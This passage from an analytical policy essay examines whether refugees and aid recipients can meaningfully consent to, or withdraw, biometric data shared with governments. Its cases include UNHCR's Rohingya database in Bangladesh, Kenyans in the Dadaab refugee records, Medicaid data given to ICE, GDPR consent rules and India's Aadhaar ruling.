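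These later uses aren't automatically wrong. A government might have a justification other than consent for passport checks. If so, withdrawing consent won't stop the checks, because they never relied on it.

### What withdrawal would require

A woman in Cox's Bazar who wants to take her data back first has to find out who has it. UNHCR's privacy notice for Bangladesh gives her a right to ask which humanitarian organisations will receive her details and why, and it lists the government bodies that will have access. She would still need to know what copies those bodies had made, and whether her family was on a list that went to Myanmar. UNHCR promises not to share her data with anyone else "without you being informed", so she should hear about new recipients, but UNHCR doesn't promise to ask her first.

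Each holder then has to act on her request. UNHCR can probably persuade a charity that relies on its database to delete a file. It has less influence over the Bangladeshi government, whose cooperation it needs to work in the camps, and almost none over Myanmar.

The notice lists rights to information, access, correction and objection, but not deletion. There is good reason to limit a right to deletion, because people could otherwise erase their fingerprints after collecting a ration, register again and collect another. The woman may not want UNHCR to erase everything, because its record helps to prove that she is a refugee and that her family came from Rakhine. She may still want the Election Commission to delete its copy. Any deletion would also have to cover backups and the saved results of earlier matches, and removing data from an AI model trained on it is harder still. Any remaining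 copy could identify her for life, because she can't change her fingerprints.

Even complete deletion doesn't reverse decisions that officials have already made. Someone still has to reopen a rejected passport application, and nobody can give back a university place that an applicant lost five years ago.

She also has to be able to do all this without losing aid. If her family would lose its rations, she is no freer to withdraw than she originally was to refuse. UNHCR warns that objections may lead to deregistration, which gives her reason to fear that loss.

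Completing only some of these steps may achieve very little. In Kenya, some people could not get identity cards because their names were in the refugee database. Officials have removed some of these names but still not issued the cards.

### Kenyan citizens in the refugee database

Kenya opened the Dadaab refugee camps in 1991 and 1992 for people fleeing war, drought and famine in neighbouring Somalia. When a severe drought hit Kenya from 1992, Kenyan citizens of Somali ethnicity began going to the camps for food, water and medical care, and many registered themselves or their children as refugees to get them. Human Rights Watch (2025) puts the number of Kenyans in the refugee database at an estimated 40,000. Adan Gure, whom Okata interviewed for *Stateless at Home*, had another motive. He registered in 2005 because he hoped to join his wife and children abroad.

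UNHCR registered refugees on the government's behalf until mid-2014. It introduced fingerprinting in 2007, partly to stop fraud in food distribution. In 2016 the government took over registration completely, and UNHCR gave it access to the database. According to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR took no additional steps at the time to tell people it was sharing their data.

UNHCR says that Kenya's National Registration Bureau had also been collecting fingerprints directly from people whom UNHCR referred for refugee documents. Fifteen of the 16 people Human Rights Watch interviewed believed they had registered only with UNHCR, but some had been too young to tell one official from another. It is therefore hard to say how many of the later problems resulted from the 2016 handover.

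Kenyans must apply for a national identity card when they turn 18. Officials compare each applicant's details and fingerprints with the refugee list and reject anyone who appears on it. Amina Saida was two when her parents moved to Dadaab in 2006. When she applied for a card in 2022, she showed the registrar her parents' Kenyan identity cards. She told Okata that the registrar refused her because she was "from Somalia".

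The registrar gave the refugee record too much weight. Human Rights Watch says UNHCR registered roughly 278,000 Somalis in Kenya between 1991 and 2014. If both of its figures are right, about one in eight people registered as Somali refugees was actually Kenyan. A match justified a closer look at Saida's application, but it was poor evidence that someone with Kenyan parents was a foreigner.

Human Rights Watch interviewed the 16 people in 2021 and 2022. A parent, another relative or a family friend had taken each of them to a camp. Two were under three at the time, and four stayed only a few hours or days to get food. One man went at age eight, after his family's 50 cows died.

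A local rights group, Haki na Sheria, found the interviewees, so their accounts can't show how common each kind of harm was. But they do show how many parts of a person's life one refusal can affect. None of the 16 could open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. One woman couldn't sit her final school exams. One man finished a technology course but never formally graduated, because he couldn't rent the gown without an identity card. Another had his brother register his two children as the brother's own so that they could have birth certificates. Police at a checkpoint detained two interviewees overnight as they travelled to tell members of parliament about the problem.

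### The Garissa judgment

In August 2021 Haki na Sheria and three of the people affected took the government and UNHCR to the High Court in Garissa. The judgment, published as Kenya Law's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), describes how they were registered. Sahal Abdi Amin was eight when his uncle registered him in 2003, and he stayed in the camp for four years until his father took him home to start school. Deka Muktar Gure, a divorced single mother, registered herself after hearing that refugees received food and medical care. Official vetting committees had since confirmed that both were Kenyan, but their names were still in the database. The third, Hamdi Muhumed, also learned he was in the database when he applied for a card.

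The petitioners said that the committees had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County and more than 4,500 in neighbouring Wajir, but that the government had not issued them cards. The government replied that these people had brought their misfortunes on themselves by lying to get aid, which was a crime, and that officials needed time to vet them properly.

Justice Onyiego ruled mostly for the petitioners on 21 January 2025. He held that citizenship by birth is an inalienable right, which people don't lose by registering as refugees. In his view, those who registered had "voluntarily lied", but this was "inevitable" because the government had not provided food, water or health care. On Olsaretti's definition, those who registered only to avoid hunger did not act voluntarily. The judge didn't need to decide whether they did, because by his reasoning they would have kept their citizenship even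 if they had registered freely and fully informed. This protects people better than a ruling that their consent was invalid, because they don't have to prove what an official told their parents 20 years ago.

He also thought that the agencies should have checked who was really a refugee, and that the government's unexplained delay since 2019 breached the constitutional right to fair administrative action. Oddly, he didn't distinguish between adults who had lied and children whose relatives had lied for them, such as Amin, who was only eight at the time.

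The judge declared Amin and Gure citizens. He ordered the authorities to take them off the refugee database immediately and give them identity documents within 60 days. He also gave the authorities 60 days to remove everyone else the committees had cleared. He refused to declare unvetted people citizens, but he ordered the government to set up or revive the committees within 60 days, begin vetting within six months and report back to the court.

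The petitioners lost on data protection. They had argued that UNHCR collected sensitive data without informed consent, then handed it over without doing an impact assessment or telling the people concerned. UNHCR took no part in the case. The judge struck out an expert report from Privacy International because nobody had asked permission to submit it. He described UNHCR and the government's refugee department as "like twin brothers or sisters" that share information for planning. He found that the petitioners had not proved a specific breach.

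That comparison leaves out the fact that the government can refuse a Kenyan a national identity card and UNHCR can't. The same fingerprints are therefore more dangerous to her when the government holds them.

By April 2026, more than a year after the 60-day deadline, the government had not finished. The commissioner for refugee affairs, Mercy Mwasaru, told Okata that it had cleared at least 14,000 people from the database since 2019 and was still working on another 26,000. She said the process was slow because security and intelligence staff had to help prevent fraud. The petitioners had already counted over 19,000 cleared people in 2021, so the government seems to have made very little progress since then, unless Mwasaru was counting only people already removed from the database.

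Adan Gure says his name is no longer in the database. After a committee vetted him in 2020, officials told him to expect a card within three months, but he was still waiting in 2026. The government issued cards to some others in January 2022, and a 34-year-old man who had recently received his told Human Rights Watch, "I am now finally recognized as a Kenyan person".

### Linking the Rohingya database to Bangladesh's identity system

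Bangladesh's government has a legitimate reason to check whether people applying for its identity documents are Rohingya refugees. Some refugees have tried to get national identity cards through brokers or with forged papers. The newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) reports allegations that brokers agreed to get cards for two Rohingya in Netrokona, a northern district, for a large sum. One received her card on 11 August 2026. Officials had uploaded the other's details to the Election Commission's server but withheld his card once the matter became known.

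The Election Commission, which runs the national identity database and the voter roll, began seeking the refugees' data in early 2025. After a meeting on 19 March, the head of its identity wing, Humayun Kabir, said that UNHCR had agreed to share it, according to Digibangla Tech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database*. But government departments could not agree on who should hold the data. Kabir told reporters that by May the foreign ministry and others had decided to keep control of it, according to Digibangla Tech's *NID : Over 13 Crore Records, Rohingya Data Awaiting Final Placement* (2025).

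In August 2025 the Commission still had no access to the database and was checking applicants in areas like Cox's Bazar by asking for their parents' identity cards, land deeds and school certificates. Kabir complained in bdnews24's *Bangladesh EC yet to access 'Rohingya database', raising concerns over fake IDs* (2025) that these checks were laborious and that the database would make them unnecessary. One advantage of the checks is that they use evidence that someone is Bangladeshi instead of a refugee record that may be wrong. But they are hard on poor citizens, who may own no land and have left school early.

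In June 2026, the Commission changed its request and was preparing to ask UNHCR for an API instead of the database, according to Risingbd's *রোহিঙ্গা তথ্য যাচাইয়ে ‘ডাটাবেজ নয়, এপিআই’ চায় ইসি*. Officials said they could then verify people without storing or controlling all the data. This would be safer, since hackers and corrupt officials would have one fewer copy to steal. But it would not address the objection of a refugee who doesn't want the Commission to use her fingerprints at all.

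A link to the Rohingya database was working at the passport office by early July. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that the government has connected the database to the national identity server through an API, which automatically compares fingerprints. UNHCR plans a broader arrangement in which seven public bodies would have access through a database developed by the Bangladesh Computer Council, a government agency.

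The system is supposed to catch any refugee who applies for a passort or tries to register as a voter. If the Netrokona allegations are true, it missed at least one. It may not yet have covered applications for identity cards, or the woman may never have given her fingerprints in the camps.

Refugees may get legal SIM cards in return. The government has begun a pilot that lets them buy the cards, and by the end of 2025 it had reached one camp, according to UNHCR. Some refugees might gladly accept passport checks in exchange for a legal phone, but nobody offered them that choice. When the Commission announced its agreement in March 2025, a youth leader in Kutupalong told Rohingya Khobor that nobody should sign or implement it without first consulting the refugees.

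### Bangladeshis who registered for relief

The link has also affected Bangladeshi citizens. Mizanur Rahman, 21, applied for a passport in July 2026 so that he could work in Saudi Arabia. His identity card was in order, but his fingerprints were in the Rohingya database, and the passport office suspended his application. His father, Mostak Mia, a day labourer, had taken three refugee families into his home in 2017. When registration for relief began, he also registered his own wife and four children, including Mizanur, who would have been about 12. Mostak Mia told Prothom Alo he hadn't known that registering them could affect their citizenship or passports.

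Some families registered because they were very poor. A man in Kutupalong told the newspaper Naya Diganta (2026) that he couldn't get three meals a day before the refugees came, so he joined the relief queue with them. Prothom Alo found that some camp leaders and staff at biometric centres had taken bribes of 1,000 to 1,500 taka per person to register Bangladeshis. It also found that at least 420 of the roughly 500 Bengali families living in the Kutupalong and Lambashia camp areas were in the database.

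Bangladesh has a correction process, whereas Human Rights Watch found no procedure in Kenya for people to have their data removed. The refugee commissioner's office in Bangladesh sends each application to the deputy commissioner, who heads the district administration, to check the applicant's citizenship. If the deputy commissioner confirms it, the refugee commissioner recommends that UNHCR remove the applicant from the database. UNHCR says that only "a limited number" of people are in the database by mistake, and that it will remove those whose citizenship the government confirms.

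The deputy commissioner, Md A Mannan, said he had received about 1,000 applications. He also said that registering as a Rohingya to get relief was illegal, and that his office would "take action in accordance with the law". Applicants therefore have to admit a possible offence to the official who decides whether they are citizens, and some may prefer to go without a passport.

The passport office needs to know how often a match is misleading among people who apply for passports, even if 1,000 mistakes are few in a database of over a million people. A Bangladeshi with a false refugee record and a Rohingya with a false identity card produce the same match, so it is reasonable to pause an application while someone works out which the applicant is. But the passport office leaves the applicant to get the refugee record removed, and Mizanur's application for removal had made no progress when Prothom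 Alo spoke to him. A deadline would help, as would letting passport officers decide based on other evidence, such as the parents' records.

### What parents can agree to for their children

Parents consent for young children because somebody has to decide, and parents usually know and care most about what the child needs. Registering a hungry child for food is well within that authority. Even a mother who knew that the registration record might cause trouble in ten years could reasonably have registered her child to get the food.

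But her authority has limits. Although she can agree to the collection of data that an agency needs to feed her child, she can't give up his nationality, any more than she could promise that he will join the army when he grows up. Her authority also ends when he becomes an adult, and there is little reason to treat what she accepted in a drought as his own decision about what a government may do with his fingerprints once he is 18.

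Other adults may have even less authority to consent for a child. Amin's uncle registered him, and Amin told the court that his parents would not have allowed it if they had known the implications. Some of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed had gone to the camps with family friends. Staff who fingerprint a child should find out who is responsible for that child, although this would have been hard to do properly during a famine.

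A government may want to penalize aid fraud so that families don't profit from it, but it can do so without refusing a passport to someone who was 12 at the time. It could recover the money from the parents or stop the family's rations.

An agency could contact people shortly before they turn 18, tell them what data it holds and help them correct it before they apply for an identity card. It could also ask again for consent to any optional uses. Someone who still depended on rations would not be much freer to refuse than her parents were. The agency also would not reach a family that spent one afternoon in a camp and went home. For such families, it would be better to stop using old childhood records in nationality checks altogether.

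The number of people affected will grow. UNHCR registered 39,669 births among refugees in Bangladesh in 2025. Under its current rules, these children will give their fingerprints when they turn five, and by then at least seven public bodies may be able to use the prints.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Governments in rich countries also find new uses for data that people gave to get help. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, officials told immigrants who enrolled that their information would not be used for immigration enforcement. In 2025 the federal health department began sharing the data with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

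California and other states sued on 1 July 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*. On 12 August, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped the government from sharing those states' data for immigration purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025).

In December the judge allowed some sharing to resume from 6 January 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*, the health department could pass on only citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. The Economic Policy Institute adds that this applied only to people in the country unlawfully. The order protected people's medical privacy much better than it protected them from arrest, since an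 address is what an immigration officer most needs.

The states soon accused the government of flouting the order. On 30 April 2026, the government agreed to stop using 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified what he had allowed (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). On 3 September, the judge ruled that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas (Becker, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). That ruling left the December order in place, so the health department could still share basic details of people in the country unlawfully. These preliminary orders last while the case continues and protect only people in the states that sued.

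Leaving Medicaid would not help someone whose address ICE already has, and she would lose her health insurance. In Kenya, parents got food and their children later suffered for it, but with Medicaid a parent may take the risk for her child's benefit. A mother without legal status may have a child who is a US citizen and qualifies for Medicaid. To enrol him, she has to give the government an address where it can find her. The court has put citizens' data off limits to ICE, but she has to trust officials to follow the order. If she is too frightened to enrol him, he goes without insurance.

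### Promises that bind only the first holder

The officials who reassured Medicaid applicants may well have been sincere, but they could not control what a later administration would do. When the policy changed, the applicants had no way to withdraw their addresses. Some applicants at least had states willing to sue on their behalf and a court with power over both the department that gave the data and the one that received it.

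Rohingya refugees have less to rely on. UNHCR tells them that Bangladesh's government has given assurances that it will not share their data with third parties, including Myanmar. The refugees are not parties to that agreement, so if a ministry broke it, they would depend on UNHCR to find out and confront their host government.

Bangladesh's data transfers to Myanmar also give reason to doubt this assurance. According to UNHCR's privacy notice, the limits it describes on sharing data with Myanmar were already in the 2018 memorandum between UNHCR and Bangladesh. Yet from 2019 Bangladesh sent Myanmar data from the joint registration, although UNHCR did not consider return safe at the time. Either the government broke the commitment, or UNHCR authorised an exception, or the memorandum is less strict than the notice suggests. UNHCR could clear this up by publishing the memorandum.

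A promise is worth more if the organisation that made it can stop the recipient from using the data. If every query from the passport office went through UNHCR's system, UNHCR could keep a log, let refugees see who had looked at their records and cut the connection if a ministry misused its access. But the government's access will run through a new database developed by its Computer Council. If that database stores copies of the fingerprints, cutting the connection will only stop the government getting updates.

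## Legal grounds used in place of consent

An organisation without valid consent may still have a right to process someone's data, because most data protection laws recognise several grounds for processing, called legal bases, and consent is only one of them. A tax office, for example, does not ask people for permission to know their income. European law also discourages organisations from relying on consent when they have much more power than the people they are asking.

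### The European rules on consent

The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data are about. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. Anyone judging whether consent was freely given must also take "utmost account" of whether the organisation made a contract or service conditional on consent to data processing that the contract doesn't need.

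The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, are more direct. Under Recital 42, consent isn't free if people have no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Under Recital 43, consent should not be a valid ground where "a clear imbalance" makes it unlikely that the person agreed freely, particularly if a public authority is asking. It also creates a presumption that consent isn't free if a service unnecessarily depends on it, or if people can't agree to some uses of their data and refuse others.

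People can sometimes consent freely despite an imbalance of power. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) describe a landowner who needs permits from two public bodies. The bodies ask whether they may merge her files to save her paperwork. She can consent freely because both bodies will still process her applications if she says no. This resembles the "known option" case, in which a family knows it will get its full ration whatever it answers.

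Not every loss counts as detriment. A fashion retailer may withdraw personalised discounts from a shopper who stops sharing her preferences, as long as she still gets the general ones. But if an app works less well after a user withdraws access to data it didn't need, the Board concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data. By that reasoning, if an agency relied on refugees' consent and then deregistered those who withdrew it, their consent would not have been valid either.

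The Board also advises organisations not to use consent for data they need to perform a contract, because the contract itself is the proper basis. By the same reasoning, a food aid agency that can't deliver rations without fingerprints should rely on another legal ground to collect them. If it doesn't need fingerprints, it should not make rations conditional on people agreeing to give them. Consent is therefore useful mainly for data that a family can refuse to give and still receive food.

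European law therefore avoids much of the philosophers' disagreement about threats and offers. On Wertheimer's account, a family can validly consent to a fingerprint check when it is the only way to share food fairly. A European regulator would more likely tell the agency to stop calling this consent and to justify the check on its merits.

Article 9 generally prohibits using biometrics to identify people unless an exemption applies. Explicit consent is one exemption, but an organisation that can't get it needs another, as well as a legal basis for the processing.

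### Amendments proposed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. The amendments were therefore not yet law, and none of those White describes would change the rules on imbalance or conditional services.

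Member states resisted several of the Commission's larger changes. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a compromise draft in May removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including a narrower test for what counts as personal data.

The proposal on biometrics could matter more to people who depend on a service. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would have created an exemption for one-to-one checks of a person's claimed identity. Organisations would have had to show that a check was necessary and proportionate, and to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. The exemption would not have covered deduplication, which is a one-to-many search.

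### Why regulators cannot enforce these rules against UNHCR

A European regulator can fine a European charity for misusing data, even if the people concerned live in a camp in Bangladesh. It can't fine UNHCR, because a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from legal process unless the UN waives it. The convention also bars governments from searching or seizing the UN's archives.

UNHCR writes its own data protection rules. Its *Guidance on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* (2018) explains that the agency uses the term "legitimate basis" instead of "legal basis" because of its privileges and immunities.

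This immunity protects refugees, since a court in a host country could otherwise order UNHCR to hand over its files on dissidents. But it also prevents refugees from enforcing their rights over their own files in court. When Kenyans sued over the refugee database, UNHCR took no part in the case.

The ministries that receive refugees' data have no such immunity in their own courts. Bangladesh has had a Personal Data Protection Ordinance since 2025, but people without legal status are in a weak position to enforce it against the government that lets them stay.

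### What the other grounds demand

UNHCR follows the Red Cross in accepting that many humanitarian organisations can't rely on consent for most of their data processing. These organisations generally have five other legal grounds.

| Ground | What the organisation must show | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital interest | Someone's life, health, dignity or security depends on the processing | Treating an unconscious patient | Does not cover later uses unrelated to the danger |
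| Public interest | The task is part of a mandate set by law and needs the data | Preparing food distribution lists for a large camp | Having a mandate does not prove that every item of data is needed |
| Legitimate interest | A specific activity needs the data, and the person's rights do not outweigh it | Checking identities to prevent fraud | Harder to justify when the risk to the person is serious |
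| Contract | The organisation needs the data to carry out a contract with that person | Paying an employee | Aid recipients usually have no such contract |
| Legal obligation | A law that binds the organisation requires the processing | Reporting staff wages to a tax office | The law may itself put people in danger |

An organisation can rely on a contract as its legal ground only if using the data is necessary for that contract, not just convenient. If an aid organisation gives its staff records to an outside company because that is cheaper, it can't claim that its employment contracts required it to. It might still have a legitimate interest in doing so, but it would have to weigh that interest against the employees' rights.

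Legal obligation calls for particular caution. A government that persecutes people can easily pass a law requiring aid workers to name them. Before complying, an organisation should ask whether the courts are independent, whether the government is a party to a conflict, and what the data could reveal. Even a list of dietary needs might show who belongs to a religious minority.

The alternatives can also protect people better than consent does. Suppose an armed group forces a woman to withdraw her consent to a medical programme. If the clinic relied only on consent, it would have to stop using her records, which is what the armed group wants. Vital interest could allow the clinic to go on treating her.

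An organisation needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. After a flood, it can record people's names without their consent in order to feed them, but it can't cite the flood a year later to justify giving the list to the police. Whichever ground it uses, it should also tell people what it is doing with their data and let them object.

### How UNHCR's own rules changed

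UNHCR's 2015 *Policy on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* listed consent first among four legitimate bases for processing personal data. The others were a person's vital or best interests, UNHCR's mandate and, beyond the mandate, the safety and security of refugees or other people. Staff collecting data were also supposed to tell people about any consequences of refusing. The vague warning of "consequences later" that refugees in Nayapara remembered would not have met this standard.

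The 2018 guidance told staff to use consent whenever people could make a free and informed choice. But it acknowledged that people who need food or cash and have no other income may see no alternative to agreeing. It listed registration as a typical procedure requiring consent, but also listed it under UNHCR's mandate, for cases where protection and aid depend on it. A refugee could therefore have the right to refuse a registration interview in one country but not the same interview in another.

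UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) lists six legal bases for processing personal data. It added contracts, investigations and legal claims, and UNHCR's own "overriding legitimate interest" to the bases in the 2015 policy, which remains in force under it for refugees' data.

The mandate basis is broad. It covers processing that is "necessary for, or otherwise enables" UNHCR's work, which could describe almost any database. Another paragraph limits data to what is necessary for a given purpose, but UNHCR chooses the purpose.

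In Bangladesh, UNHCR now tells refugees in a notice that it processes their data under its mandate, because it needs the data to deliver protection and essential help. It also cites public order, security and Bangladesh's data protection ordinance. For data processed between UNHCR and the government, it gives their unpublished 2018 memorandum as the legal basis.

These grounds justify different uses of data. UNHCR's mandate to protect refugees clearly covers keeping a list of people who need food. It is much less clear that the mandate covers helping the Election Commission keep refugees off the voter rolls, even if that is a proper aim for the Commission. Under the 2018 guidance, a purpose that is legitimate for a government may not be legitimate for UNHCR, and new purposes need a new basis. UNHCR assures refugees that ministries will see no new categories of data, but that doesn't address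 the new uses ministries will make of the existing categories.

UNHCR could reply that it can't protect anyone in Bangladesh without the government's cooperation, and that sharing data helps to secure that cooperation. This may well be true. But the same argument could justify nearly anything the government asks for, so UNHCR would need to explain why each use of the data is worth the risk to refugees.

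### The case for and against dropping consent

Where people cannot refuse, it is more honest for an agency not to rely on consent. If an official will turn a hungry mother away unless she agrees to hand over her data, asking for her consent disguises a requirement as a choice. If the data later reach the wrong people, the agency can also use her signed form to shift the blame, saying that she accepted the risk, although she had no way to inspect the database or predict a coup.

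An agency that does not rely on consent has to justify its own decision to process people's data. Under UNHCR's guidance, it must then take more responsibility for assessing the risks and benefits, especially where the technology is new and many parties handle the data. UNHCR is far better placed to make this assessment than a newly arrived refugee family.

But when an agency relies on its mandate instead of consent, a person loses the ability to stop the processing without giving a reason. The processing goes ahead unless she objects and persuades the agency that she has legitimate grounds. Even then, under the 2015 policy, UNHCR can restrict its response because of its "overriding operational needs and priorities".

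The agency also judges for itself whether it needs the data. UNHCR decides that it needs a person's fingerprints, hears her objection and rules on her complaint. Its staff may be sincere and still overestimate how much their work depends on a system they have spent years building.

Many refugees may never have heard the question about sharing their data with Myanmar, and those who did may not have felt free to refuse. But if UNHCR had relied on its mandate as the basis for sharing the data, staff would have had no reason to ask, and even a well-informed refugee could not have stopped the sharing by saying no.

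An agency can use different legal grounds for different data. It could rely on its mandate for the few details it needs to provide a ration, and ask for consent for everything else. It could also seek people's agreement as a safeguard when the law doesn't require it. The Council of the EU's May draft takes this approach to scientific research, distinguishing consent to take part in a study from consent as a legal basis for processing data. In either case, the agency has to accept a refusal, because asking for permission and then going ahead without it would be worse than not asking.

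### India's Supreme Court and Aadhaar

Indian judges decided whether the government could make biometrics a condition of welfare. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 let the government require the number from anyone claiming centrally funded benefits. People without a number had to apply for one, but could identify themselves in another way until it arrived.

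On 26 September 2018, in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, the Supreme Court upheld section 7 of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. Opponents had argued that the section violated the right to privacy, which the court had recognised as fundamental a year earlier.

Justice A. K. Sikri, who wrote the main opinion, applied a proportionality test. The government's measure had to help achieve a legitimate aim. It would fail the test if a less intrusive measure would work equally well, or if the harm to people's rights outweighed the benefit.

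Sikri accepted that the government was trying to stop people from claiming under false or multiple identities, so that welfare would reach those entitled to it. He thought Aadhaar collected very little data, and he noted that its opponents could not suggest a less intrusive alternative. In weighing privacy against welfare, he treated food and other basic support as part of human dignity too. The majority considered a modest loss of privacy reasonable in order to get help to hundreds of millions of poor people.

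The majority knew that biometric checks sometimes fail, but thought the government should fix the failures rather than abandon the system. They relied on the government's assurance that nobody would lose benefits because of a failed check.

The court did impose some limits. Section 7 could cover only welfare aimed at deprived groups, so exam boards could not demand Aadhaar. The court also struck down rules requiring people to link Aadhaar to their bank accounts and phone numbers. Children enrolled by their parents had to be allowed to leave the scheme as adults, but only if they did not intend to claim benefits that required Aadhaar. This condition made leaving hardest for those most likely to need rations.

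Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented. He considered the whole Act unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of parliament cannot block. He also thought section 7 was so broad that it could make life in India impossible without Aadhaar. The government had to prove that less intrusive measures would fail, and he thought it had not. He objected that no independent regulator supervised the authority running the system. He gave much more weight to authentication failures than the majority did, because even a small error rate can leave many people without food.

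Chandrachud had the better argument about who should have to prove necessity. The government ran the welfare system and held the fraud records, so it could investigate alternatives far more easily than its opponents. But the majority were right that doing without biometrics could also hurt poor people, if others were taking their food under false names. Evidence was needed on how often that happened and whether fingerprints would stop it, and researchers had already been gathering some in the state of Jharkhand.

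### Safeguards for people who cannot refuse

Indian welfare claimants at least had a court that could overrule the government, but refugees cannot take UNHCR to court. An agency that stops relying on consent therefore has to give refugees other ways to challenge it.

An organization that relies on a legal ground other than consent should start by showing why it needs each type of data and why each recipient needs access. It may need to know a family's size to calculate a ration, but that is not a reason to share the family's fingerprints with a passport office. Collecting data can also be necessary but disproportionate. Iris scans might be the only way to catch a handful of duplicate claims, but that would hardly justify creating a database that a hostile government could obtain.

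People need a right to object without risking their food. UNHCR's 2018 guidance already lets staff block a particular recipient from seeing an asylum-seeker's data if she has good reason to fear that recipient, and she stays registered. Staff could do the same for a refugee who objects to the Election Commission seeing her data, instead of warning her about deregistration. UNHCR could also adopt the stricter European rule, under which an organisation must stop using a person's data when she objects, unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh her interests.

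Someone independent should assess the likely harm before an agency signs a data-sharing agreement. UNHCR's 2022 policy requires impact assessments for high-risk processing, but the agency only has to consider and acknowledge their recommendations. A written requirement may not be enough, since UNHCR had one in 2018 and still did not carry out a full assessment in Bangladesh. It would be safer to block any transfer until the assessment is published, leaving out only details that would endanger people.

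Complaints should go to someone outside the agency. At present, a refugee first complains to the UNHCR official responsible for processing her data. If she is dissatisfied, she can ask for redress from a committee with at least one external member. But the committee only makes a recommendation, and the High Commissioner, who heads UNHCR and appoints the committee, decides.

The possible remedies are also limited. UNHCR can give the complainant information or a copy of her data, correct or delete the data, stop processing them, or apologise in writing. The policy rules out financial compensation and does not list restoring lost aid as a remedy. A family that lost its rations for refusing a scan could therefore win its case and receive an apology without getting its rations back.

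UNHCR could allow stronger outside review without opening refugees' files to national courts. The World Bank, which also has legal immunities, has an Inspection Panel that hears complaints from communities harmed by its projects. The panel reports to the Bank's board instead of its management. A similar panel for refugees' data would be more useful if it could suspend a transfer while it investigated.

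Refugees also need representatives, because many of their objections concern everyone in the camp. An individual complaint could not have settled whether the cards should include the word "Rohingya". Under the 2018 guidance, UNHCR may reject "bulk requests" that it considers clearly designed to obstruct its work, but it should normally treat requests from a lawyer acting for several people like any others.

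Representatives could read a draft agreement, question officials about it and demand changes before anyone's data was transferred. They could not consent on behalf of others, so each person would still need her own right to object. Because refugees in Bangladesh cannot elect leaders, UNHCR would have to find another way to choose representatives. It could pick a few dozen adults at random from the registration database, invite them to take part and pay for them to get independent legal advice.

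## Whether aid delivery needs the data

UNHCR defended withholding rations from families in Nayapara partly by saying that biometrics prevent fraud. If an agency can't share food fairly without fingerprints, a family has a weaker complaint about having to give them. Whether the agency needs fingerprints depends on how much food goes to people who claim twice, and on whether it could stop them less intrusively.

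### What fingerprints can catch

Agencies search for duplicates at registration and check people's identities again when they collect food. Each check catches some kinds of diversion and misses others.

| What goes wrong | Search at registration | Check at collection |
|---|---|---|
| One person registers twice | Catches it | Misses it |
| Someone collects with a bought or borrowed card | Misses it | Catches it |
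| An official adds invented people | Harder, because each name needs someone's fingers | Harder, for the same reason |
| A person who doesn't qualify registers once | Misses it | Misses it |
| Staff hand over less food than they record | Misses it | Misses it |
| Food disappears from a warehouse, or a contractor overcharges | Misses it | Misses it |

The fourth row describes the Bangladeshis who paid bribes to register as Rohingya refugees. They gave their own fingerprints, so the system could match them correctly at every distribution.

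People in the aid sector told The Engine Room and Oxfam that the biggest fraud problems arose in the supply chain before aid reached recipients. They thought it unfair to put the burden of checks on recipients, but they had no figures to show where most of the money went. The researchers found no public comparison between the cost of a biometric system and the cost of the fraud it was meant to prevent. The Engine Room returned to the subject in 2023 and still found little evidence of a clear benefit.

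UNHCR's own accounts don't settle whether aid delivery needs the data. It reported 188 fraud cases and losses of $3.2 million between 2021 and 2024, when it was spending about $5 billion a year. The reported losses are less than two cents per $100 spent, which is implausibly low for an organisation that works mostly in countries with serious corruption. The UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), found that inconsistent definitions of fraud in UNHCR's policies contributed to inaccurate reporting. OIOS's *Audit of arrangements for fraud prevention, detection and response* (2026) found that UNHCR had never assessed its fraud risks across the whole organisation and had rated partner organisations in Bangladesh and three other countries as low risk, although earlier audits had found warning signs of fraud. The audit didn't cover fraud by refugees, which OIOS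 had examined before. But if UNHCR doesn't know how much it loses to fraud by staff, partners and suppliers, it can't show that fingerprinting recipients is the best way to save money.

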